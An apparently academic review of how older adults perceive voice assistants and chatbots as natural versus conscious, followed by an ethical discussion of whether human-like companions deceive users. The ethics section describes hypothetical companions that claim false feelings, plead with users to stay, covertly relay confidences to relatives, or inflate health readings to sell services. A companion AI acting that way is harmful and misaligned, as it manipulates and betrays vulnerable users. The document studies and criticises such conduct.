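Participants in a study by Chin and colleagues likened a voice assistant to a stone, a tree, a mushroom and a Roomba (a robotic vacuum cleaner), as well as to people. Chin and colleagues sorted these answers by agency, autonomy and animacy (how alive or mobile the thing is). A tree is alive but does not act, and a Roomba moves but is not alive, so a respondent could place either one anywhere between "machine" and "human" on a rating scale, depending on which quality they had in mind.

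"Human or machine" is therefore a poor way to describe a relationship, but the role a user gives a device does not establish what the user believes about it. Someone can treat a robotic cat as a pet while knowing it is a machine. Pemberton and colleagues did not measure whether participants thought Kitty could feel, so the pet role cannot show that they attributed more experience to it than to Alexa.

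### A category between living and non-living

Some researchers think people are beginning to see talking machines as a new kind of thing. Kahn and colleagues suggested that people perceive robots as something between living and non-living. According to *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2022), Festerling and Siraj later investigated the same idea for voice assistants, under the name New Ontological Category Hypothesis, and found inconclusive evidence.

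The best support among older adults for the idea that an assistant fits neither of the old categories comes from the 71-year-old who described Alexa as an object when silent. When asked how she thought of it, she also said, "I think of it as that's Alexa". Her answer could reflect that view, or she could have found the question odd or had no better word.

Pradhan and colleagues' participants described Alexa as a person on some occasions and as an object on others. The researchers interpret this as evidence that Alexa does not belong to a stable category of its own, because if it did, people should describe it as in between most of the time. The 2022 review raises another possibility, that adults are redrawing the boundaries of the existing categories so that assistants fall clearly on one side.

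Even "moving between categories" may overstate what happened. A woman of 72 said that Alexa seemed like somebody talking back to her, but added, "Not that I'm crazy, because I know it's not". Her feelings about Alexa changed during a conversation, apparently without changing her belief about what it was. The woman with the phantom friend sometimes pictured a relative's face for the voice and wondered "what if this was my daughter in law", which seems like deliberate imagining.

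Beliefs may actually shift for people with dementia. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025), a review of earlier studies, concludes that people with dementia waver between seeing a robot as an artefact and as a living being. Some tried to feed a robot or check its diaper, while mechanical movements or a plush texture could make people notice that it was not alive. These results may not apply to the smart speaker studies, which used devices without bodies. Tang and colleagues also screened out people with significant cognitive impairment.

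Researchers could distinguish these accounts by asking the same people whether the device is alive, whether it can feel, and whether it seems as if someone is there. They would ask several times, both during a conversation and while the device is silent. If people place the device in a new category, they should give a mixture of yes and no answers that stays much the same each time. If they switch between categories, their answers about life and feeling should change with the situation. If they only feel that they have company, they should keep answering "no" to those two questions, while their answer about whether someone seems to be there changes.

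## Why an agent can seem natural but not conscious

Some of the older people who lived with Alexa enjoyed its company but insisted that nobody was there. On the Godspeed questionnaire, they would presumably rate Alexa high on fake–natural and low on unconscious–conscious. Psychologists have several explanations for this combination, but it appears less clear-cut in the ratings collected so far than in the interviews.

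### How large the gap is

Almost no published figures compare older users' ratings of naturalness and consciousness. Cohn and colleagues chart both averages for Baby Boomers but don't give the numbers, and Tobis and colleagues report only the average of all five items for the TIAGo robot. Giorgi, Rajapakse and colleagues (2025), in *Older Adults’ Perceptions of Robots with Differing Intelligence in Social Multi-Robot Interactions*, asked 23 older adults about 16 qualities of robots, including "genuine" and "authentic" but not consciousness.

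The best item-by-item evidence comes from adults of all ages. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduced AnthroBench, an automated test that counts human-like behaviours in a chatbot's replies, such as expressing empathy or describing a childhood. To test whether these behaviours affect real users, the researchers had 1,101 adults aged 18 to 90 (average 36) chat for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

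Hidden instructions described one version as sentient, with a body, emotions and a personal history, and able to make friends with users. The other version's instructions ruled all of this out, banned the word "I", and allowed it to tell users that it was just a language model. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI system. Afterwards they rated it from 1 to 5 on four Godspeed items.

| Item | Human-like version | Restrained version | Difference |
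|---|---|---|---|
| Fake–natural | 4.20 | 3.71 | 0.49 |
| Machinelike–humanlike | 3.99 | 3.01 | 0.98 |
| Artificial–lifelike | 3.97 | 3.06 | 0.91 |
| Unconscious–conscious | 3.83 | 3.23 | 0.60 |

Participants rated both versions as more natural than conscious, by 0.37 points for the human-like version and 0.48 for the restrained one. But neither version's average consciousness rating fell on the "unconscious" side of the scale, whose midpoint was labelled "neither unconscious nor conscious". The human-like version's average was close to 4, which meant "somewhat conscious".

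The more human-like instructions also raised both ratings, consciousness slightly more than naturalness, which suggests that people based their judgments of consciousness at least partly on the conversation. However, the instructions changed what the chatbot claimed to be as well as how it talked, so the result doesn't show that finding a chatbot more natural leads people to think it more conscious.

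People rated the restrained version higher for consciousness (3.23) than for human-likeness (3.01), even though its instructions forbade it to claim any inner life. An agent evidently doesn't have to seem human to get a middling rating for consciousness.

These figures suggest that chatbots tend to seem more natural than conscious, but they do not show that most people find chatbots both natural and not conscious. Ibrahim and colleagues also give no results by age, and their participants were 36 on average, so the study is weak evidence about people in their seventies.

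Another questionnaire, the Human-Robot Interaction Evaluation Scale, gives a better reason to treat the two judgements as separate. The scale, described in *Physical embodiment and anthropomorphism of AI tutors*, groups "natural" with "humanlike", "alive" and "real", and puts "conscious" in a different group with "intelligent", "rational" and "intentional". If ratings follow these groups, people who call a robot conscious are often judging how clever it seems more than whether it can feel.

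### How many people attribute consciousness to chatbots

In a 2024 study, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked people in the United States directly about consciousness in large language models. Most participants attributed at least some conscious experience to the models, and those more familiar with AI systems attributed more.

Attributing "some" consciousness to an agent can mean very little. In an experiment on trust, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, people rated ChatGPT from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). Someone who answers 5 has in a sense attributed some consciousness to ChatGPT, but may only be unwilling to rule it out.

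This helps reconcile the survey with *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how people respond to chatbots' apologies. About 66% of its participants emphasised that chatbots lack human-like qualities such as emotions, consciousness or autonomy. A person could emphasise this and still answer 5 out of 100 in the survey. The same participants reported a moderate to high liking for casual chat with chatbots, so people can enjoy talking to a chatbot while attributing little inner life to it.

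The wording of the question matters too. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people to "rate your impression of the chatbot", which people could read as asking either how conscious it seemed or how conscious they believed it was.

Evidence on older people in particular is scarce, and they could plausibly attribute either more or less consciousness to chatbots than younger people do. If familiarity with AI raises attribution, older adults should attribute less, because fewer of them use chatbots. If knowledge of machines lowers attribution, as the theory of Epley and colleagues implies, they should attribute more. Familiarity is different from knowledge, since someone can talk to ChatGPT every day without learning how it works.

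### Judging the conversation and judging the thing

The simplest explanation is that the two items measure judgments of different things. Users can judge whether a conversation is natural by listening to it, but to judge whether the agent producing it is conscious, they also draw on their beliefs about what computers are. If this is right, changing how an agent talks should mainly affect how natural it seems, and changing what people believe about its nature should mainly affect how conscious it seems.

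*Altered neural processing of evaluative feedback from presumed conscious AI* (Peters, Ohlsen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing the second prediction. The 40 participants received positive, neutral and negative feedback about themselves from what they thought were three sources: a person they had met, ChatGPT, and "AICA-2", which the researchers presented as a new AI system capable of conscious processing. All the feedback was in fact random.

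Participants rated the human 2.37 standard deviations more conscious than ChatGPT. They rated AICA-2 only 0.37 standard deviations above ChatGPT, so describing an AI system as conscious closed about a sixth of the gap between ChatGPT and a person. The feedback was random, so it could not have made one source seem more conscious than another. The ratings must have come mostly from what people believed about each source, although meeting the human beforehand may have contributed.

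There is some evidence that a brief interaction can make robots seem more sincere to older adults. In a study by Giorgi and colleagues, participants played a game with two robots, one that gave correct answers and one that kept making mistakes. Afterwards, they rated both robots as more sincere, genuine and authentic than they had rated robots beforehand, but their ratings for qualities such as reliability and intelligence didn't change significantly. The comparison isn't ideal, because the earlier ratings were of robots in general and the later ones were of two particular robots.

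*Voice Over Body* reports that older Japanese participants in group conversations led by a robot or a smart speaker wanted the agent to have a more human-like and expressive voice, but also liked that it was mechanical and would not take things personally. This preference for an agent that sounds human but lacks human feelings is hard to express on a scale that runs from machine to human.

But seeming natural and seeming conscious are not completely separate, because people also use the conversation as evidence about the agent. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which perceived consciousness depended more on whether a chatbot reflected on itself and expressed emotion than on how knowledgeable it seemed. Remarks such as "I might be wrong" have a similar effect, according to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*. Appearance also matters. In a 2013 experiment,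 *Robots with Display Screens*, people perceived more mind in a robot when its screen showed a more human-like face.

This explains the AnthroBench ratings fairly well. Both versions of the chatbot were fluent, so both seemed natural. Participants knew that both were AI systems, which probably held down the consciousness ratings, but one version was told to present itself as having an inner life and the other was told not to. People's beliefs about machines seem to shape their initial judgment of whether an agent is conscious, and the conversation then shifts that judgment somewhat.

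### Thinking without feeling

Another explanation draws on the distinction between agency, the ability to plan, remember and decide, and experience, the ability to feel. It assumes that people readily attribute agency to a machine, but not experience. Jang and colleagues argue that agency fits people's idea of a machine because machines are built to compute and carry out tasks, whereas people regard feeling as a defining feature of being human. Holding a natural conversation requires only agency, since the agent has to follow what the user says and reply sensibly.

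We would expect people to rate an assistant high on agency (capacities such as memory) and low on experience (capacities such as pleasure). Gray and colleagues' respondents saw the robot Kismet roughly this way. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, children likewise attributed about as much agency to a chatbot as to a human, but significantly less experience. We can't infer older adults' views from children's, but the same pattern in such different groups suggests that it doesn't depend on having grown up with a particular technology.

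The explanation predicts a middling rating for consciousness rather than a low one, because consciousness was associated almost equally with agency and with experience in Gray and colleagues' survey. Suppose a user would rate an assistant 4.5 out of 5 for thinking and 1.5 for feeling, and gives the two equal weight when rating its consciousness. The result is (4.5 + 1.5) / 2, or 3. The restrained AnthroBench chatbot's consciousness rating was also close to the middle.

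It also implies that the contrast between "natural" and "conscious" understates what people deny. The user in this example gives a neutral rating for consciousness but is fairly sure that the assistant feels nothing. The trust experiment's questionnaire could detect this because, after the question about consciousness, participants separately rated ten states related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, and ten related to experience, such as fear and pleasure. *The Embodied Hijack* reports that people's attributions to language models varied along distinct dimensions.

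People are usually reluctant to attribute feelings to machines, but not always. As described earlier, people rated the chatbot Cure's capacity for experience more than a point higher when it claimed a painful past. An older person who hears a companion device talk about its feelings every evening might come to believe it has some.

### Social habits without belief

People may also respond socially to a machine without forming any view of its mind. In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon argued that people learn social rules so thoroughly that a few cues, such as language or turn-taking, are enough to trigger them, without any belief that the machine has feelings.

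The best-known evidence is a 1990s experiment on politeness. People gave a desktop computer a better review when that computer asked for their opinion than when a different computer asked, much as they might soften criticism given in person. People who do this usually say that being polite to a computer makes no sense. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review of newer systems, which found that users regularly ascribed beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that they acknowledged had none, especially systems that used language and responded to what people said.

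Ibrahim and colleagues' participants may have described the chatbot in human terms even when they were, on average, close to neutral about whether it was human-like. A computer program estimated whether each written description would fit better with human pronouns or with words such as "it". Even for the restrained version, which was instructed not to say "I", the typical description was about three times as likely to fit human pronouns. For the human-like version, it was four times as likely.

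The politeness result has not held up well. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the experiment in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023) and found no sign of politeness. ("CASA" stands for "computers are social actors", the usual name for Nass's theory.) Heyselaar suggests that people respond this way only to technology that is new to them. If so, the habit should be strongest when someone gets their first smart speaker and fade over the following months. That might apply to many older users, but the home studies do not show a consistent decline, and some people came to see Alexa as more of a friend.

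The theory also explains behaviour better than it explains ratings. Habit can explain why some older people thanked their Echo Dots, but people fill in questionnaires deliberately, so the theory needs a further assumption to explain high ratings for naturalness. Perhaps a conversation feels natural until the agent interrupts the usual habits, for example by forgetting the previous sentence. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

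### Depictions and make-believe

In *Social Robots as Depictions of Social Agents* (2023), Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer compare a social robot to a puppet or an actor on stage. The audience is aware of the physical object, its performance, and the character it depicts. A theatregoer can cry when Ophelia drowns while knowing that the actor is unharmed. Similarly, a user can be fond of the character called Alexa while knowing that the device is a loudspeaker.

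On this account, "natural" describes how well the agent performs its character. "Conscious" has a further ambiguity, because the character may be conscious even though the device is not. People will therefore give a high rating if they are judging the character and a low one if they are judging the device. This could explain why the human-like version of the AnthroBench chatbot scored 3.83 among people who all knew that it was an AI system. It played a character with emotions and a past, and some participants may have rated that character. A direct test could ask, for instance, whether "the character you talked to" has feelings and, as a separate question, whether "the computer program" does.

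Make-believe is similar, but the user takes a more active part, like a child who helps to keep a pretend tea party going rather than someone watching a puppet. Some products encourage this. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* notes that apps such as Replika and Character.AI let people have relationships with systems that play real people, fictional characters or personalities the users design themselves. Someone who has designed a companion knows that it is partly invented. The woman who pictured her daughter-in-law as Alexa's voice did something similar with a much simpler device.

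Both ideas fit companionship better than they fit practical uses. When an assistant reminds an 80-year-old man to take his pills, the pills and the time of day are real. He isn't pretending, and he may not be thinking of a character at all. If a conversation mixed chat with reminders, he would have to keep changing his attitude. People can do this, but allowing for it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any response fits one attitude or the other.

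Some people also take an agent's performance for real consciousness. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was conscious, after it described itself as "happy or sad at times". Few experts agreed. Lemoine knew far more about such systems than most users do, so knowing that a machine produces the words does not always lead people to treat them as a performance.

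### A fixed view of machines

Some users may have decided in advance that no machine can feel. Their consciousness ratings should then stay low whatever the agent says, though they could still rate it as highly natural. Some people had clearly made up their minds this way, including the 75-year-old man who found the idea of artificial conversation repugnant.

Cohn and colleagues asked participants whether the system was like a real person. Those who had given it high ratings were more likely to mention the quality of its answers, while those who had given it low ratings were more likely to appeal to a general belief about machines. One participant wrote that "you can never imitate a real person". Not all such beliefs counted against human-likeness, since another participant believed that every AI system once had a human brain.

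The AnthroBench averages put a limit on how common the sceptical view can be. Suppose that a share *p* of participants would answer "completely unconscious" (a rating of 1) for any chatbot. The average would be highest if everybody else answered 5, and would then be

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 5 = 5 − 4*p*

The human-like version averaged 3.83, so *p* cannot be more than about 0.29. Since Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned people to the two versions, roughly the same limit should hold for the whole sample. The true share is probably much smaller, because the others are unlikely to have all chosen 5. A fixed and absolute denial therefore cannot explain how most of these participants answered, though it might be more common among people over 70.

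The one relevant comparison of age groups is hard to reconcile with the view that older adults have a settled belief that machines are nothing like people. *Age-Related Differences in the Perception of Robotic Referential Gaze in Human-Robot Interaction* found that older adults gave a robot higher anthropomorphism scores than younger and middle-aged adults did, when such a belief should have produced low scores. Older adults' scores were also nearly the same whether or not the robot used its gaze to communicate, while younger people's scores varied more. That consistency could reflect a fixed opinion, but older adults may simply have paid less attention to the robot's gaze.

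Views can also change with use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the chatbot's internal workings to make its behaviour more or less relationship-seeking. By the end, participants' general beliefs about AI consciousness had shifted. A shift in either direction counts against the idea that people make up their minds about AI consciousness before they use a chatbot.

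More people may hold fixed views than the averages suggest. *AI models as consciousness attributors* reports that the same feature of a conversation made a chatbot seem more conscious to some people and less conscious to others. To someone certain that machines cannot feel, an agent's "I was so sad to hear that" is false and may make the whole agent seem more fake.

### Three difficult users

The explanations are easier to tell apart when a person's feelings seem to conflict with their stated beliefs. For example, an older woman might say that her talking companion is not conscious but feel guilty whenever she switches it off. Gray and colleagues found that people were more reluctant to harm characters they saw as more capable of feeling, so her guilt could mean that she attributes more feeling to the device than she admits. But her guilt could have other sources, and the best way to relieve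 it may depend on the source.

| Source of the guilt | What she thinks is wrong | What should relieve it |
|---|---|---|
| A belief that it can feel | Switching it off hurts or frightens it | Convincing her that it feels nothing |
| Social habit | Leaving without a word is rude | Saying goodnight first |
| Make-believe | Her friend in the story is left alone | A change to the story, such as "she's gone to sleep" |

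Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that this kind of feeling doesn't always come from a stronger sense that somebody is there. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Their sadness rose by about 2 points out of 100 per week, while they felt less connected to the chatbot, less understood by it and less convinced that it was aware of their thoughts and feelings. However, sadness is different from guilt, and the rise came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

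When a man says of his assistant, "I know it isn't real, but", his meaning depends on how he finishes the sentence. "But it seems rude not to answer" suggests a habit, "but I like to imagine there's somebody in the kitchen" suggests make-believe, and "but sometimes I wonder" suggests that he isn't quite sure. "Real" is also ambiguous. He may mean that the assistant is not a human being, which is compatible with thinking that it has feelings of some other kind. An interviewer who writes down only "I know it isn't real" will record a firm denial that he may not have intended.

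Doubt about whether an agent is conscious fits best with the idea that people weigh the conversation against their beliefs about machines, because a fluent and apparently thoughtful agent gives them evidence on both sides. Most of the other explanations are harder to reconcile with doubt. People who hold a fixed view or are enjoying a performance are not unsure, and social habits operate without any opinion at all.

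Such people can go undetected when they give a middling Godspeed rating, and some of the AnthroBench ratings near the midpoint may well have come from them. It would help to ask respondents how confident they are. It would also help to ask about the future separately, because someone can be certain that a smart speaker feels nothing and still have no idea what to expect of machines in twenty years. *Digital Companionship* (2025) asked users of ChatGPT and Replika whether AI sentience might ever arise and, if so, when.

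### Whether people deny it to seem sensible

All of these explanations assume that people's answers reflect what they really think. A sceptic could argue that calling a chatbot natural carries no social risk, whereas calling it conscious may make a person look foolish, and that the gap between the two ratings reflects embarrassment. Older people have particular reason to worry if they fear that an odd answer will make others doubt their mental sharpness. The 72-year-old woman who said "Not that I'm crazy" about her impression of Alexa may have had this worry.

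*The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds* sums up one possible explanation for such denials in the heading "Anthropomorphize first, ask questions later". On this view, people first see a mind, then reconsider. They may remember what they know about machines, or they may think about what a reasonable person ought to say. Questionnaire answers don't show which of these reasons applies.

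Embarrassment cannot be the full explanation, because many people do not deny that agents are conscious. Most of Colombatto and Fleming's respondents attributed some consciousness to language models, and both AnthroBench averages were above the midpoint. But participants in online studies answer without anyone watching, and someone interviewed at home by a researcher may feel more pressure to deny it. The firmest denials in this literature do come from face-to-face interviews with older people.

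Brain activity can be used to check people's ratings without relying on what they are willing to admit. Peters and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp and examined a response that reflects early attention and begins about 200 milliseconds after feedback appears. The response was larger for feedback from the supposedly conscious AICA-2 than for feedback from ChatGPT. This difference tended to be larger in participants who rated AICA-2 as more conscious relative to ChatGPT (a correlation of 0.43 in size). The ratings therefore seem to reflect a real difference in how people took the feedback. However, this was an exploratory analysis of 40 people, and the invented system may have attracted attention because it was new.

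Researchers could measure the effect of embarrassment more directly with a list experiment, which political scientists use to study sensitive opinions. Half the respondents would see four harmless statements about technology, and the other half would see the same four plus "My assistant may have feelings". Each person would report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody could tell who had agreed with the sensitive one. If the averages were 2.1 and 2.3, about 20% of people would have agreed with it. If only 5% said yes when an interviewer asked them outright, the estimated share hiding their view would be about 15%. The method needs large samples because the estimate comes from a small difference between two averages.

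Even a large difference would need careful interpretation. Someone may first feel that an assistant is aware, then think about it and decide that it is not. She has changed her mind, and her considered answer is as much her own belief as her first reaction was. She would be hiding her belief only if she still privately thought that the assistant was aware.

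## Whether a human-like agent deceives its user

Some users come to think that a talking companion cares about them. If it does not, its makers may have wronged those users, even if the users are happier as a result. The best-known version of this argument is in *In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006), an article on aged care. The article is about robots, including robotic pets such as Sony's dog Aibo, but its argument applies to any machine that seems affectionate, including a chatbot.

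### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The machine leads its user to believe that it cares about them, and this belief is false.
2. The user benefits from the machine's company only because of that belief.
3. Producing such a belief is wrong, even when the user welcomes it.

Sparrow and Sparrow conclude that it is unethical to use robots as companions or to provide emotional care. They argue that robots lack real concern for people because such concern depends on sharing human frailties. Unlike a machine, a friend who cries with a bereaved man understands loss and death. They accept that there would presumably be nothing wrong with robot friends that had genuine feelings, but they think such robots very unlikely. If a robot has no care to offer, they argue, people can feel cared for by it only by being mistaken about it.

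Sparrow and Sparrow give several reasons for the third premise. People have a minor duty to see the world as it is. More importantly, most people want to have friends, not just to believe they have them. They illustrate this with Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives people a convincing illusion of a better life. They argue that most of us would refuse to live in it because we care about more than how our lives feel. A lonely man who wrongly believes that his companion loves him may be happier, but he still lacks the love he wanted and no longer knows that he should look for it elsewhere. Anyone who deceives him to make him happy also fails to respect him as a person.

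In a footnote, Sparrow and Sparrow accept that users who are not mistaken about a robot might enjoy it, but they expect the benefit to be small, like that of an interesting view from the window. Their argument therefore implies that a companion either deceives its user or does them little good. To rebut it, a critic must show that a companion can do its user substantial good without deceiving them.

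### Kinds of deception

A machine can mislead people about many things besides its feelings. The philosopher John Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robotic deception by what the misleading signal is about. (Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, discusses robots, but the distinctions also suit chatbots.)

| Kind | What the signal misleads people about | Example in eldercare |
|---|---|---|
| External state deception | Something in the world outside the machine | A health assistant exaggerates a blood pressure reading to sell a monitoring plan |
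| Superficial state deception | A capacity or inner state that the machine lacks | A companion says "I was worried about you all night" |
| Hidden state deception | A capacity or inner state that the machine has but conceals | A robot closes its eyes as if asleep while its microphone keeps recording |

Danaher defines a robot as deceptive when its signal violates the expectations people normally have of such signals and serves an ulterior end. That end may be that of someone behind the robot, so he recommends asking whose motives the signals really serve. If a companion robot asks an older man to stay and talk, the request might serve him, his worried daughter, or a company that earns more when he talks for longer.

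Sparrow and Sparrow's argument concerns superficial state deception, which Danaher thinks is usually not deception. He argues that nobody can observe another person's feelings directly, so even a husband or wife has to judge from behaviour. If a robot consistently behaves as though it cares about someone, that person is justified in treating the care as genuine. This position, which Danaher calls "ethical behaviourism", is about what counts as good evidence for moral purposes and leaves open what feelings ultimately are.

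The position is less convincing for chatbots that run on language models. Training can make a chatbot express love and worry whether or not it feels anything, so its words are weaker evidence of feeling than a dog's whimper.

Danaher also requires the behaviour to be consistent, which makes his position less permissive than it first appears. If a companion told a woman it wanted her to see her friends, but pleaded with her to stay whenever she tried to end a conversation, he would count it as a false friend. If it merely failed to detect that she had stopped eating, he would call its affection incomplete, not deceptive.

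Danaher considers hidden state deception the most serious kind and compares it to betrayal. An older woman might confide in a companion about her son because it seems to listen as a friend would, without realising that it sends him a summary. The deception is equally wrong whether or not she thinks the companion is conscious.

In *Deceitful Media* (2021), the media scholar Simone Natale uses the term "banal deception" for everyday illusions that make a technology easier or more pleasant to use, and which people hardly think of as deception. A smart speaker that says "good morning" in a warm voice is an example. An 80-year-old man may know the speaker is a machine and still enjoy the greeting, and he helps sustain the illusion by answering. Natale does not consider these illusions harmless, because people rarely question influences they hardly notice.

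### Whether users are mistaken

The first premise is false of many users. Someone who thinks an agent has no awareness can hardly believe that it cares about them, and the previous section described older people who enjoyed Alexa's company while insisting that it had no awareness. But other people attribute some consciousness to chatbots, so the premise may be true of them. Whether a companion deceives someone depends on what that person believes, so a designer cannot determine in advance whether it will deceive each buyer.

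Sparrow and Sparrow anticipate part of this reply by saying that the mistake can be unconscious and consist of a person's automatic reactions to a robot. This makes the premise true of more people but the mistake less serious. If smiling back at a robot counts as a delusion, so does crying at a film. Danaher describes an opposing view from Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, who argue that human-like cues trigger emotional reactions without requiring any false belief.

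A better defence of the premise would appeal to uncertainty. A woman who says "sometimes I wonder" about her companion does not have a settled false belief, but a company could still exploit her doubt by having the companion say that it misses her. She might then spend more time with it in case it really does.

### Whether the benefit depends on the mistake

Some of the benefits of companion robots do not depend on deceiving anyone into thinking that the robot has feelings. Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey give examples in *Granny and the robots* (2012). When researchers introduced Paro, a robotic seal, to a group of care home residents, the residents talked to one another more and showed fewer physiological signs of stress. In another study, an 84-year-old man talked much more to his children after he began using an Aibo, a robotic dog, partly because it gave them something to talk about.

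People can also take comfort and enjoyment from something they know is fiction. Sharkey and Sharkey suggest that older people may willingly suspend disbelief when they play with a robotic pet. They cite research by Sherry Turkle and colleagues in which children still saw two robots, Cog and Kismet, as possible friends after researchers had shown them how the robots worked. This is weaker support than it seems, because the explanation may not have changed what the children believed. To show that children can see a robot as a friend while understanding what it is, researchers would also need to show that the children had accepted the explanation.

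Feeling loved is the hardest benefit to explain without assuming that the user is mistaken. A joke can be just as funny when a machine tells it, but "I missed you" is comforting mainly because it implies that somebody did. A user who knows that nobody did might still enjoy hearing it, as one woman in the 2019 smart speaker study enjoyed Alexa's goodnight, but a machine's goodnight replaces only a small part of what a long marriage provides.

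Evidence about how long the benefits last is mixed. The director of a Japanese care home said that residents liked a talking robot called ifbot for about a month and then lost interest, as Sparrow and Sparrow would expect of people who are merely amused. But a 2008 study in long-term care found that visits from an Aibo reduced loneliness about as much as visits from a real dog. *Granny and the robots* points out that the study's comparison group had no visits, so a person who came to chat might have helped more than either.

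An experiment could test the second premise. Researchers would give the same companion to two groups of older people and teach one group, over several sessions, how it produces its replies. After a few months they would measure loneliness and ask everyone whether the companion cared about them. If the lessons changed people's beliefs but not their loneliness, the benefit would not depend on the mistaken belief. If the benefit disappeared along with the belief, Sparrow and Sparrow would be right about that kind of companion.

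### Whether a welcome mistake is still wrong

Nozick's machine is an extreme comparison because it replaces a person's whole life. A widow who talks to a chatbot in the evening can still see her friends the next day. Most people who would refuse to live in the machine happily spend an evening at the theatre. Sparrow and Sparrow's reasoning is much more persuasive when an artificial companion replaces human relationships than when it fills an hour that would otherwise be empty.

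In *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, Coeckelbergh (2017) questions whether "deception" is the right description and compares talking machines to stage magic. A magician creates an illusion, but the audience knows that it is a trick and takes part in it. Coeckelbergh regards the illusion of a social machine as a performance that designers, users and devices create together. On this view, an older man who jokes with his smart speaker is taking part in the performance rather than being deceived by it.

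The comparison with stage magic works only for people who know they are watching a performance. A magician who used the same tricks to persuade a grieving widow that he could contact her husband would be a fraud. So Coeckelbergh's account does not show that false beliefs are harmless when users hold them. Its strength is in explaining why a lifelike voice or a friendly manner need not produce false beliefs.

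Many people also accept some deception for a person's own good, such as a white lie, usually because the person benefits and would probably not object on learning the truth. The same test is reasonable for companions. A woman will probably not mind learning that her chatbot's cheerful "good morning" was automatic, but a man who learns that the volunteer who telephoned him every day for a year was a machine may feel humiliated, even if he enjoyed every call.

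Sparrow has since put less weight on what users believe. In *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow (2015) imagines a future in which machines provide all care for very old people, and argues that it would be a dystopia even if those people were happy. He appeals to objective welfare, meaning things that make a life go well whether or not the person notices them. He thinks these include respect and recognition from other people, which a robot cannot give.

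This version of the argument does not assume that users are mistaken, so evidence that they deny the agent is conscious does not weaken it. However, it mainly counts against replacing human carers with machines. It is a much weaker objection to giving a companion agent to someone who still receives the same visits and care.

### Intention and harm

Companies can reply that they never meant anyone to think their product had feelings. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper defend a strict definition of deception as intentionally creating false beliefs. They argue that using the robotic seal Paro involves no deception, since it can comfort people without anyone intending them to believe it is a real seal. On their view, deception in robotics is wrong only when the deceiver manipulates someone for the deceiver's own benefit.

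In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) reject this definition and argue that deception depends on whether someone ends up with a false belief. Predators mistake a harmless butterfly for an inedible one because of its markings, although nobody designed the markings to fool them. In dementia care, staff sometimes give people ordinary baby dolls to prompt memories and conversation. The manufacturers made the dolls as toys for children, but many of the people who receive them come to believe that the doll is a real baby, and some give up their own bed for it.

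If deception needs no intention, it cannot always be blameworthy, so Sharkey and Sharkey judge whether it is wrong by its effects on individuals and society. They worry that people who think a robot cares about them may neglect their human relationships, tell it secrets that it passes on, or buy things at its suggestion. People may also trust a robot's judgement too much. Good intentions do not excuse a manufacturer that should have foreseen such harm.

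They suggest prohibiting robots for uses such as the care of vulnerable older people unless the manufacturer can show that the robots improve wellbeing. The manufacturer would bear the burden of proof, as with a new medicine.

One advantage of judging deception by its harm is that researchers can look for evidence of the harm. Another is that it permits using Paro to comfort someone with dementia, which Sparrow and Sparrow's argument seems to forbid. But not all of the harms on the list result from the user's false belief. One of the most serious is that relatives may visit less because they think the robot is meeting an older person's need for company. This could happen even if the older person knows that the robot is a machine. The family would then hold the false belief, so making sure the older person understands what the robot is would not restore the visits.

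The test also has trouble with deception that does no visible harm. Suppose the man with the daily telephone calls dies without learning the truth. He was happier, he lost no money and his family visited as often as before. Sharkey and Sharkey's test gives little reason to object, while Sparrow and Sparrow would say that he wanted a friend and did not have one. Many people will feel that something was wrong, which suggests that harm is not the only thing that matters.

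### A willing user

Consider a mentally able woman of 78 who has designed a chatbot companion called Henry. She tells her friends he is a retired sea captain, asks him about his voyages and says goodnight to him. When her granddaughter asks whether Henry is real, she laughs and says of course not.

She is not deceived about Henry's feelings, because she does not think he has any. She seems to benefit from the game, so Sparrow and Sparrow's only remaining objection is that the benefit must be slight, and she can judge that better than they can. Sparrow has also criticised relationships with robotic pets as sentimental. Sentimentality is at worst a mild fault, and someone who knows she is pretending hardly seems guilty of it.

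She could still be the victim of hidden state deception, because the company knows more than she does about how Henry works. Agreeing to pretend that Henry is a sea captain does not mean agreeing to let the company analyse her stories for advertising, or change the software so that Henry begs her not to leave.

She might also gradually stop pretending and start believing if she became lonelier or began to lose her memory, without her or anyone else noticing when it happened. A relative could ask her about Henry from time to time, as the granddaughter did. Her answers would be better evidence of what she believes than how affectionately she talks to him.

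### A person with dementia who sees a relative

An 84-year-old man with dementia might hear his companion agent's voice, believe it is his late wife, and ask, "Is that you, Margaret?" His belief is false, and any comfort he feels may well depend on it, so the question is whether it is wrong to leave the belief uncorrected or to encourage it.

The duty to see the world accurately carries little weight here, because he may be unable to fulfil it. Sparrow and Sparrow's point about what people want is harder to dismiss, because he wants Margaret herself and not the impression of her. But telling him the truth will not bring her back either, and he may grieve as though he had just learned of her death, then ask again an hour later.

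The companion could gently change the subject without correcting his mistake by saying, "I'm here. Would you like some music?" This reply is the easiest to defend morally, since it may calm him without adding anything false. Saying "Yes, it's me" would confirm the mistake. If the family had given the companion a copy of Margaret's voice, they would have helped to cause the mistake.

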